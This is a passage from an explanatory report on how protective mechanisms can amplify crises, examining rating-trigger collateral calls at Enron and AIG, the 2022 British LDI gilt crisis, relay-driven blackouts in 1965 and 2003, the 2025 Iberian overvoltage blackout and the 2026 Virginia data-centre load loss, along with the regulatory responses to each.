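In mid-October 2001 the energy trader Enron reported a quarterly loss of $618 million and cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Bad press and an SEC inquiry followed, according to Senate testimony by Pellecchia (2002) of the rating agency Fitch. Fitch had rated Enron BBB+ since 1993, three notches above the level at which a company loses its "investment grade" status. The agencies kept Enron at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December (Lawrence Journal-World, *Credit-rating firm claims Enron lied*). Enron's rating triggers made a $690 million note payable early and required it to repay, refinance or put up cash for another $3.9 billion, according to ABI, an association of bankruptcy professionals.

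The triggers sped up Enron's collapse, but the company would probably have failed without them because it had used partnerships to hide massive debts. The statement that accompanied the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron* described a "systemic and catastrophic failure" among the regulators, analysts and agencies that were supposed to be watching. Late downgrades also make triggers more dangerous, because demands that might have come over several months arrive within days. An agency that knows a downgrade could bankrupt a company has a reason to delay it, although Moody's says it will not hold back a downgrade on those grounds.

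### AIG, September 2008

AIG, a company with about $1 trillion of assets, had a unit that sold credit default swaps, which insure the buyer against losses on a bond or similar investment. The swaps that caused most of the damage covered bundles of debts that included many risky mortgages. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the rescue, explains that the collateral AIG owed depended on the bundles' market value and ratings and on AIG's own rating.

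These causes reinforced each other. McDonald and Paulson (2015) explain in *AIG in Hindsight* that many contracts let AIG ignore the first part of any fall in value while its rating stayed high. If this allowance is 8% and a $1 billion bundle loses 10% of its value, AIG has to put up $20 million. If a downgrade then removes the allowance, the total rises to $100 million, although the bundle has not lost any more value. They compare the uncollected part to a loan from the swap's buyer, so a downgrade is like calling in that loan.

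Their figures for these swaps show how the demands grew:

| Date in 2008 | Demanded | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8bn | $13.2bn | $2.5bn |
| 12 September | $23.4bn | $18.9bn | $4.5bn |
| 15 September | $32.0bn | $19.6bn | $12.4bn |
| 16 September | $33.9bn | $22.4bn | $11.4bn |

GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), an audit for Congress, gives the order of events. On Friday 12 September 2008, AIG warned the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, that it was in serious trouble. Over the weekend, estimates of the cash it needed rose from $20–40 billion to as much as $124 billion. One group of investors proposed a $30 billion rescue, but only if the rating agencies promised to keep AIG's rating at AA−. On Monday the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and all three big agencies downgraded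 AIG. AIG had expected downgrades to cost it $13–18 billion in cash, but GAO puts the actual figure at $20 billion, including payments to end contracts. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

Almost three-quarters of the collateral demanded by Monday predates that day's downgrades. Most of that earlier amount probably reflects the falling value of the mortgage bundles, although AIG's previous downgrades had also increased the demands. Monday's downgrades explain much of the $8.6 billion jump since Friday, but their effect is hard to separate completely from that of falling values. The French bank Société Générale demanded another $5.5 billion. It had an 8% allowance on $18.6 billion of swaps, so removing the allowance would account for only about $1.5 billion of that.

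AIG was also losing cash through its bond-lending business. Borrowers had left cash with AIG as security, and AIG had invested much of it in mortgage securities that it could no longer sell at acceptable prices. Between 12 and 30 September, the borrowers demanded about $24 billion back. They were protecting themselves against AIG's failure, but they were competing with the buyers of AIG's swaps for the same cash.

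AIG might have failed even if its creditors had been patient. McDonald and Paulson estimate that it had lost about $50 billion on the two businesses by the time of the rescue, and they find that many of the mortgage investments did fail to pay in full. By November, AIG had borrowed so much through the rescue loan that officials feared another downgrade. The government bought $40 billion of AIG shares to reduce the debt, and a company financed by the Federal Reserve bought the insured bundles from the swaps' buyers. The buyers cancelled the swaps, so AIG faced no further collateral calls on them.

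### British pension funds, September 2022

In the British crisis, falling bond prices caused the collateral calls. Many British pension schemes have promised their members fixed pensions for decades ahead. When long-term interest rates fall, a scheme has to set aside more money today to pay those pensions. Gilts, which are British government bonds, rise in price when rates fall, so holding them offsets the extra cost. Many schemes could not afford enough gilts and also wanted to own shares, so they used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to buy more gilts.

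*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) illustrates the risk with a pension scheme that has £100 and puts £30 into an LDI fund. The fund borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts fall by 10%, its holdings are worth £135 and its capital halves to £15. To return to its original leverage, the fund must either get £12 from the scheme to repay debt or sell £60 of gilts. After a 20% fall, it has no capital left. Most real funds borrowed much less, but the same arithmetic applied to them.

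The scheme in the example still has £70 elsewhere, and higher interest rates may have improved its finances by making its pension promises cheaper. The difficulty was moving the money in time. Trustees had to approve transfers, and pooled funds, which serve several schemes, had to collect from many small schemes at once. Pinter and colleagues found that pooled funds sold a larger share of their gilts than funds with a single investor. British life insurers, which are economically similar to pension schemes but did not separate their assets in this way, came under less stress.

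On Friday 23 September the government announced large tax cuts, and gilt yields jumped. A letter to Parliament from the Bank of England's deputy governor, Cunliffe (2022), describes the following days. On Monday, LDI managers warned that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. By Tuesday evening, several managers expected some of their funds' debts to exceed their assets. Those funds would have had to start closing the next morning, and the banks that had lent to them would probably have sold the gilts they held as collateral. In four days, 30-year gilt yields had risen more than twice as much as in any other four-day period since 2000.

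On Wednesday 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts, and 30-year yields fell by more than a percentage point that day. Higher gilt prices restored some of the funds' capital and reduced the collateral they owed, which gave pension schemes time to send the funds money. The Bank considered lending instead, but the funds needed to reduce their debts and a loan would have increased them, according to *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023). The Bank was ready to buy up to £65 billion, but bought only at distressed prices and set 14 October as the end date. It spent £19.3 billion and had sold all the gilts by 12 January 2023.

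*Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023), an article on the Bank staff's blog, Bank Underground, estimates that the funds had sold only about £6 billion of gilts before the Bank stepped in. Pinter and colleagues put the total over five weeks at about £25 billion, so most of the selling happened while the Bank was buying or afterwards. They measured the effect of the selling on prices by comparing gilts of similar maturity that LDI funds held in large and small amounts. At the peak, the selling had lowered prices by about 7%, roughly half of the total fall.

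This implies a feedback gain of about 0.5 by the rough rule applied to the 1987 crash. The gain would probably have been higher without the Bank's purchases. The researchers attribute the other half to the government's announcement, but they did not measure that half directly, so it could include other causes, such as the Bank's confirmation a day earlier that it would start selling gilts it already owned. Hedge funds also seem to have deliberately held off buying while they waited for prices to reach bottom, according to the same researchers' working paper, *Fire sales of safe assets*.

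### Making the clauses safer

Disclosure would let creditors add up the claims on a company's cash before they lend. In the Moody's survey, companies had disclosed only 22.5% of their triggers in their filings, and only 6% of the demands for collateral. Some companies discovered triggers they hadn't known about. But disclosure does not reduce the demands. AIG's last quarterly report before its rescue warned that a one-notch downgrade could bring collateral calls of up to $13.3 billion, and a second notch about $1.2 billion more, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008).

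In those figures, nearly all the demands come at one rating level. A graduated contract spreads them across several. In the earlier example, if each of the five partners could demand only $50 million per notch, the first downgrade would trigger $250 million in demands and leave the company with $550 million. But graduated steps give a company time only if its rating falls gradually. Standard & Poor's lowered AIG's rating by three notches in one day, which would have triggered several steps at once.

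Creditors can also rely less on ratings by collecting collateral in full as prices change. AIG would then have posted collateral earlier, and a downgrade could not have made a backlog of it due at once. International standards introduced after the financial crisis require banks and other large financial firms to do this for most new privately negotiated derivatives. But collateral calls then follow market prices more closely, which is how the British funds got into trouble. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, also tend to demand more collateral when volatility rises. Since 2013, European rules have required them to limit this effect, for example by collecting an extra 25% in calm periods, which can then offset increases in a crisis.

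Creditors have good reasons not to give up this protection entirely. Without it, they would charge more, lend for shorter periods or refuse to lend. By 16 September 2008, the buyers of AIG's swaps had received about two-thirds of the collateral they were demanding, which would have reduced their losses if AIG had failed. Cunliffe calls margin requirements, the rules on such collateral, "a vital part of the financial system". The case is much weaker for triggers that require immediate repayment of a large debt, because they can cause the bankruptcy the creditor fears. They can also be difficult to remove. The pipeline company Northern Border Partners had promised to offer to buy back $475 million of notes if it lost its investment-grade rating, but the offer would have put it in default on its bank loan.

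Larger buffers reduce forced sales without taking collateral away from creditors. Before the 2022 crisis, British stress tests assumed that yields would rise by at most one percentage point in a short time. In March 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise of at least about 2.5 points. A rise of that size could cut the price of a 20-year gilt by 40 to 50%, so a fund holding only such gilts would need to finance nearly half of them with its own capital. The larger buffers leave pension schemes with less money to invest elsewhere.

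Pinter and colleagues think that faster transfers between schemes and their funds would help more than limits on borrowing, because the schemes had enough assets. Since January 2025, the Bank has had a facility for lending to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds against gilts when the gilt market is in severe difficulty. Lending to a scheme may work better than lending to its LDI fund, because the scheme can pass the cash to the fund as capital, which the fund can use to repay debt.

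## Why did protective relays spread the 2003 blackout?

Protective relays on a power grid act within seconds, usually before anyone in a control room can respond, whereas AIG and the British pension funds had hours or days to meet their collateral calls. On 14 August 2003, relays working as their owners had set them spread a blackout from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes, and tens of millions of people lost power.

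### Telling a fault from a heavy load

A fault is a short circuit, such as when a power line touches a tree. It draws a very large current, which can damage equipment, and lowers the voltage in the surrounding area. If the fault lasts, nearby generators can fall out of step with the rest of the grid. A relay therefore signals circuit breakers to disconnect the line, often within a tenth of a second.

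Disconnecting the line removes the fault, but customers still use as much electricity as before. Power stations keep supplying them through the remaining lines. The current divides among those lines according to their impedance, or opposition to alternating current, without anyone choosing its route.

The usual relay on a transmission line is a distance relay, which estimates how far away a fault is by dividing voltage by current to get an impedance. Every extra kilometre of line adds impedance, so a low result means a nearby fault. The relay has three zones:

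- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly more, and trips after a short delay.
- Zone 3 reaches well beyond the end of the line and trips after one to two seconds, as a backup in case the equipment on the next line fails.

The delays give the relay nearest the fault time to act first. But a heavy load at low voltage also gives a low impedance reading. Suppose a line has an impedance of 40 ohms, and its zone 3 covers every reading below 120 ohms. At 200,000 volts and a normal current of 1,000 amps, the relay measures 200 ohms. When a neighbouring line trips, the current rises to 1,500 amps and the reading falls to 133 ohms, still outside zone 3. The extra load also pulls the voltage down by 15%, to 170,000 volts. At the normal current, that voltage would give a safe reading of 170 ohms, but at 1,500 amps it gives 113 ohms.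 A second or two later, the relay disconnects a line that has no fault.

Real relays also measure the lag between the voltage and current waves, which is normally different for a load than for a fault. The two lags become more similar when a line carries a lot of reactive power, which supports the voltage but does no useful work for customers. Grids under stress tend to have heavy reactive flows as well as high currents and low voltages.

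### 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had let trees grow too close to its lines. Its alarm software failed at 14:14, and its operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect a problem. From 15:05, three of its 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its rated load.

The relays on those three lines responded to real faults. But each loss put more current on the remaining lines, and the local 138-kilovolt network began to fail too. The regional coordinator, which should have warned FirstEnergy, was relying on outdated information about which lines were in service.

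The Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57 without a fault. It was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, and its reactive flow was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day. Its zone 3 relay could not distinguish these conditions from a distant fault. The trip cut the last 345-kilovolt route from south-eastern Ohio to northern Ohio.

Over the next three minutes, more lines in Ohio overloaded and tripped, but slowly enough for the grid to settle after each loss. The next 345-kilovolt line tripped at 16:08:59.

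| Time | Line | What tripped it |
|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Zone 3, on overload and low voltage |
| 16:08:59 | Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum | A ground fault first, then zone 3 after the line reconnected |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central | Zone 3, on high current with voltage at 80% of normal |
| 16:10:36 | Argenta–Battle Creek, Argenta–Tompkins and Battle Creek–Oneida | Zone 3, or zone 2 set to act like it |
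| 16:10:38 | Perry–Ashtabula | Zone 3 |

Several of the Michigan relays were zone 2 devices that reached more than twice the length of their lines and had no deliberate delay. Computer reconstructions show that, unlike the Ohio lines, the lines supplying Detroit from the west and north were not overloaded before they tripped. Sudden swings in power and voltage probably tripped them.

Once the Perry–Ashtabula line disconnected, Detroit and Cleveland had only one major connection to the rest of the eastern grid, through Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700. Power surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania and New York, where it tripped more lines, and protective equipment disconnected many power stations.

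### How much difference did the relays make?

Zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays acting like them, tripped thirteen important lines within five minutes of the Sammis–Star line tripping. The U.S.-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that these relays greatly expanded and accelerated it but did not cause it. An overloaded line heats up and may take 20 or 30 minutes to sag into something. One Ohio line carried 160 to 180% of its normal rated load for 20 minutes before it tripped. If the others had lasted that long, operators might have had time to cut off some customers in Ohio and save the rest of the region.

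The task force called the relays a "common mode of failure" because they shared the same weakness. But they tripped in a cascade, because each trip changed the current and voltage on other lines. No single event tripped them all directly.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report by the North American reliability body, gives the relays a smaller part. It counts something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it, and it lists the failed alarms, the operators' poor awareness of their own grid, the trees, and weak support from the regional coordinators. It puts Zone 3 relays under "other deficiencies". NERC also thought that the equipment in place could hardly have stopped the cascade after Sammis–Star tripped.

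The two accounts are compatible, since NERC was explaining why the blackout happened and the task force was also explaining how it spread so far. There is strong evidence that relays made the blackout spread faster. It is less certain that slower relays would have made it much smaller, because someone would have had to use the extra time, and FirstEnergy's operators had already missed chances to act. Equipment that automatically cuts off customers when the voltage drops would not have depended on operators. The task force's modelling suggests that such equipment might have acted by 16:09:06 and reduced or prevented the later overloads, but north-eastern Ohio had none.

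### The relay that started the 1965 blackout

On 9 November 1965 a relay started a blackout without any fault or fallen line. Five 230-kilovolt lines carried power north towards Toronto from the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 plant at Niagara. According to the Federal Power Commission (1965), a backup relay disconnected one of them at 5:16:11 p.m. Its load moved to the other four, which all tripped within about two and a half seconds.

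The relay's setting was a response to an earlier failure. In 1956 a circuit breaker failed to open after a fault, and the plant lost all its generation, causing an outage in Ontario and north-western New York. Ontario Hydro, the plant's owner, later extended the reach of its backup relays. To detect faults far down the line, they had to trip at about 375 megawatts, well below what the line could safely carry.

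The 375-megawatt setting left a wide margin when Ontario Hydro chose it in 1963. By November 1965, problems at another power station and the approach of winter had raised the average flow on the first line to 356 megawatts, and an ordinary fluctuation was enough to trip the relay. The operators did not know about the setting.

The other four lines were then likely to trip. If the load divided evenly, each took on about 94 megawatts, so any line with the same setting that already carried more than about 281 megawatts would trip. About 1,500 megawatts that had been supplying the Toronto area then flowed south into New York, where the lines could not carry it. The blackout affected about 30 million people.

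### Hidden failures

Engineers call a defect like this a hidden failure. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* defines it as a defect that "remains undetected until some other system event" causes it to start a cascading outage. It can be a broken part, a wiring mistake or an unsuitable setting.

Suppose a zone 3 relay's timer is broken, so the relay trips immediately instead of waiting. Nobody notices on an ordinary day, because nothing enters zone 3. When a fault occurs on the next line, that line's own relay disconnects it correctly, but the broken relay also disconnects a healthy line. The relay's region of vulnerability is the part of the grid where a fault would expose the defect. In this example, a longer reach makes that region larger.

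The Ontario relay fits the definition because its setting was unsuitable. The 2003 relays fit it less well, since zone 3 settings were an accepted design with a known weakness, and many regions had already stopped using them on high-voltage lines.

Relays are involved in most large disturbances. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* reports that they were involved in 75% of major North American disturbances from 1984 to 1988. Power Magazine's *NERC* reports that the reliability body estimated that protection systems helped cause nearly 45% of the larger disturbances in 2007, and said they had contributed to every major one since 1965. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) attributes 70% of double outages, in which the grid loses two components, to relays that operated wrongly.

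Relays act in almost every disturbance, so "involved" can mean very little. More recent figures cover only misoperations, in which protection equipment trips when it shouldn't or fails to trip when it should. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports misoperations in 34 of 60 transmission-related events in 2024, or 57%, compared with 66% the year before. Across the whole grid, there were 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 protection operations that year, a rate of 5.6%. Incorrect settings and relay failures were the most common causes. In the western grid, the rate was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

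The contrast between 57% and 5.6% is much weaker evidence that misoperations are dangerous than it appears. If each operation had an independent 5.6% chance of going wrong, an event with 15 operations would have a 58% chance of including at least one misoperation, even if misoperations never made anything worse. The reconstructions of the 1965 and 2003 blackouts are better evidence that relays can spread an outage.

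### What the relays protected

A grid without relays would be much worse, because an uncleared fault can destroy a line or transformer. Replacing a large transformer can take months, whereas operators can reconnect an undamaged one within hours. During the 1965 blackout, steam plants shut down to prevent serious damage to turbines and other equipment, and most areas had power back within about half a day.

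Relay trips also helped end the 2003 cascade. Once they separated the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid, the disturbance could not spread further, and areas to the south and west kept their power. Most of New England also kept its power after it separated.

This defence is strongest for trips on real faults and weaker for trips after one or two seconds of overload, since an overloaded line can often survive for many minutes. The best argument for zone 3 is that it also protects against a failed breaker, like the one at Beck in 1956. Engineers have generally preferred an unnecessary trip to an uncleared fault. That makes sense for a single line, where an unnecessary trip normally does little harm, but the harm is much greater when the neighbouring lines are already overloaded.

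### The relay loadability rule

After the 2003 blackout, NERC wrote a standard, PRC-023, to stop relays from tripping on loads that lines can carry in an emergency. NERC's *Project 2010 13 1 Phase 1 of Relay Loadability Transmission* links the standard directly to backup relays that operated in 2003 without a fault on their lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved the first version, which applies to local distributors and to owners of transmission lines and generators.

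Under the standard's basic test, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal emergency rating, with the voltage at 85% of normal. If that rating is 1,200 amps for the line in the earlier example, its relay must tolerate 1,800 amps at 170,000 volts, which it reads as about 94 ohms. Zone 3 then can't extend to 120 ohms for ordinary loads, so the overload that read as 113 ohms would no longer trip the line. Relays can often keep a longer reach for real faults by using the difference in timing between voltage and current.

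The rule leaves some risk at very low voltages. The East Lima–Fostoria Central line tripped at 80% of normal voltage, below the level in the test. At that voltage, a relay set exactly at the limit on the example line would trip at about 1,700 amps, still about 40% above the line's rating. A deeper voltage drop or a violent power swing could trip it at a lower current.

Grid owners had started checking their relays before the rule became mandatory, and many relays needed changes. NERC's *Protection System Review Program* (2006) gives the results for lines of at least 200 kilovolts. Of 10,914 line ends with zone 3 relays, 20% did not meet the new criteria. NERC accepted technical exceptions for 297 of these. The other 1,885 needed changes, though four-fifths of them needed only a new setting. A second review, of other relays that could trip on heavy loads, found problems at 22% of 11,499 line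 ends.

These reviews show that the weakness was widespread and usually cheap to fix, but not how many blackouts the changes prevented. Misoperations fell from 1,170 in 2020 to 1,085 in 2024, even though protection systems operated more often. This is encouraging, but the figures cover every kind of misoperation and start a decade after the rule's approval. A better test would compare how relays with old and new settings respond to similar overloads. In July 2026, NERC was still awaiting approval of guidance on practical relay loadability settings and planned to publish its first annual engineering analysis of misoperations by the end of the year (NERC, 2026).

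## Can power plants and data centres endanger a grid by protecting themselves?

Power stations disconnect from the grid when the voltage could damage their equipment, and data centres switch to their own batteries and generators when the supply falters. In 2025, power plants that disconnected because of high voltage drove the voltage higher and blacked out Spain and Portugal. In Virginia in 2026, data centres suddenly disconnected and also pushed up the voltage, but the grid kept running.

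### Why losing a customer or a power station can raise the voltage

A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. Generators speed up and the frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use, and it falls when they produce too little.

Voltage varies from place to place and depends heavily on reactive power. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long high-voltage line absorbs reactive power when it is heavily loaded and produces it when it is lightly loaded. When a large customer disconnects, the lines that supplied it carry less power, so the voltage rises. Losing a power station can have the same effect, because the lines that carried its output are less loaded and the station stops absorbing any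 reactive power it had been taking from the grid.

The two losses therefore move the frequency in opposite directions, but both can raise the voltage.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, some for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by overvoltage.

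In the half-hour before the collapse, power had twice begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators stopped the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain. Both measures reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service, and operators had to switch the rest on by hand.

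Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant producing 100 megawatts and absorbing 20 megavars of reactive power would absorb only 10 if it halved its output. Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The voltage rose, and some rooftop solar panels disconnected to protect themselves, followed by the large disconnections.

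| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip |
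| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the collapse is complete |

The three large losses added up to 2,010 megawatts, and smaller plants brought the total to more than 2,500 megawatts. Each loss reduced how much reactive power the remaining plants could absorb, which raised the voltage and brought more plants to their thresholds. The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came only about one second later.

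### Plants that disconnected too early

Even plants that followed the rules could disconnect at or just above the highest voltage the grid was allowed to reach. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, whereas the usual European maximum is 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service.

The panel found that some plants had set their thresholds below even these limits. Others tripped without a delay to let a brief spike pass. Enlit adds that some protection systems measured the voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid, so they could trip on a local problem. Many renewable plants also share substations, and a single trip at a substation disconnects every plant connected through it, whatever the plants' own settings.

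ENTSO-E's briefing gives no total for the generation that disconnected too early. When the panel published its first report in October 2025, it still did not know what had caused most of the trips in the 928-megawatt group, although overvoltage protection accounted for some (Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*).

Correct settings would have helped but might not have been enough. The voltage stayed above 110% of its nominal level, or 440 kilovolts on the main grid, for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). At that level, plants with correct settings could disconnect too. But the voltage might never have risen so high if the first plants had stayed connected.

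### Did cutting off customers make it worse?

When the frequency falls too far, load shedding automatically cuts off some customers so that demand matches supply again. It worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. The frequency was falling because excessive voltage had made plants disconnect. Cutting off customers helps restore the frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

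Load shedding cannot have started the cascade, because it came after the large losses of generation, but it may have worsened the overvoltage in the last few seconds. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that load shedding sometimes does this on power grids, but does not find that it did so on 28 April. EPRI is an American research institute, and the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that load shedding worked correctly on its own network, but said it lacked the information to judge what happened on local networks.

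Local networks now contain a lot of solar generation, so cutting off a neighbourhood at midday to reduce demand can also remove supply that the grid needs. The panel recommended redesigning load shedding to avoid this and adding defences that respond to rapid changes in voltage.

### How much of the blame belongs to the safeguards?

The panel found no single root cause. Its simulations showed that more reactive power capacity could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

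Some conventional power stations had not adjusted their reactive power as the rules required. EPRI points out that fewer power stations able to control the voltage were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. EPRI's sponsors own power stations and so have an interest in drawing attention to how the grid was run, but the panel also concluded that voltage control was inadequate.

These weaknesses raised the feedback gain by letting each disconnection push the voltage up further. Better voltage control could therefore have stopped the cascade even if some plants had kept their faulty settings.

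Spain had warnings before the blackout. EPRI describes frequent overvoltage disconnections, including some at about 10:30 that morning. The panel wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days, because it may reveal a bad setting before that setting contributes to a blackout.

### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Dominion Energy owns the local power lines, and PJM operates the wider grid, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a wire pulled loose on one of Dominion's 230-kilovolt lines, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused a fitting to overheat.

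The line's relays cleared the fault within about a twentieth of a second. Wharton (2026) reported for PJM in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that no relay had misoperated and no circuit breaker had stuck. Dominion's equipment then tried several times to reconnect the line. This is normal practice because many faults, such as those from lightning, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another brief drop in voltage.

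At 7:56:33, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The voltage rose, and another 1,099 megawatts of load switched over at 7:57:40. Dominion's load fell by a net 3,869 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two drops. PJM usually rounds this to 3,800.

The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM told power stations to produce less and restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. NERC's rules allow 30. Some capacitor banks, which produce reactive power, tripped automatically because the voltage was high, and operators switched on reactors, which absorb it. The capacitor trips lowered the voltage, whereas the plant trips in Spain had raised it.

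### Three dips in a minute

A smaller event in the same area two years earlier helps to explain why so many data centres disconnected at once. On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected all of it.

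Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies. In most of these systems, a battery takes over as soon as the voltage drops, and the load returns to the grid when the voltage recovers, often within a fraction of a second. Other systems use a heavy flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

Many data centres also count the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. This is a sensible precaution for one site, since repeated dips suggest an unreliable supply and batteries do not last long.

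But the grid's attempts to reconnect the line caused the voltage dips that these sites were counting. In 2024 the failed line caused six dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. About 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts of load disconnected at the third dip. This was mostly a common-mode trip, because the sites followed the same rule and experienced the same dips.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
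|---|---|---|
| Voltage dips | 6 in 82 seconds | 6 in about 81 seconds |
| Data-centre load lost | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | most of it after hours | within 30 minutes |

The first wave in 2026 also fits the counting rule. By 7:56:33 the original fault and three failed reconnections had caused four dips in less than half a minute.

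The second wave looks more like a cascade. PJM attributes it to the high voltage that followed the first wave. But the last two failed reconnections came at 7:57:25 and 7:57:30, shortly before the second wave, so further voltage dips may have caused some of these sites to disconnect. The findings are preliminary, and telling the two causes apart would require records from inside the data centres. Even if high voltage caused the whole second wave, each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of only about 0.37 megawatts in the second, well below the level at which a cascade grows.

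PJM said in August that the event did not significantly affect reliability, but in November it called such events serious threats. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the grid coped well but the load at risk is growing. The two main clusters in northern Virginia can draw up to about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts, though not necessarily at the same time. PJM already serves around 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and expects up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030.

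### Ride-through rules

A ride-through requirement obliges a power plant or a large customer to stay connected during a brief disturbance, or to reconnect promptly afterwards. It sets how far the voltage or frequency may deviate from normal, and for how long, before the site may disconnect.

Suppose a rule requires data centres to tolerate dips of up to a tenth of a second and to draw full power from the grid again within one second. Batteries could still supply the computers during a dip, and diesel generators could start in a real power cut. All six dips in 2024 were short enough for this rule to cover. But the rule would also have to cover repeated dips, or a site could tolerate each one and still disconnect from the grid after the third.

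Grid operators can also reduce the problem. NERC advises them to consider nearby data centres when they decide how many times to try reconnecting a line. Fewer attempts would produce fewer dips, but a line with a temporary fault might stay out of service longer.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about large computing sites. It was the third in NERC's history. *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies, such as collecting the settings of backup systems, testing new sites and installing devices that record how sites behave during faults. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August but did not have to carry out the actions. The alert did not bind the data centres, because they were not registered with NERC.

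On 16 July, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) report in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* that the order required the first set by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027, but left the content to NERC.

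The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first set mainly covers connection rules and technical data. NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

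PJM decided not to wait and asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own ride-through rules for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, to take effect on 16 January 2027 (PJM, 2026). New sites would have to comply before they could operate, and existing ones would have a year to do so. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event, but does not estimate by how much.

Texas has moved faster. Its grid operator has recorded more than 25 incidents in which 100 to 450 megawatts of large computing load disappeared. According to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026), the first sites built to the state's new ride-through standard were about to start operating in November. Cooper, who runs the energy company ON.energy, argues that these sites are proof that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing development. They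 may be evidence that developers can build to the standard, but nobody can tell how well it works until the sites have been through real faults.

### The industry's objections

Marshall (2026), in *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*, reports that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, wants standards that reflect what data-centre equipment can tolerate and do not single out one industry. The coalition also said in May 2026 that better communication had greatly reduced such events in Virginia, and in some cases eliminated them. It said it knew of no such events caused by data centres in Texas. The Texas incidents may have involved cryptocurrency mines, which also count as computing sites.

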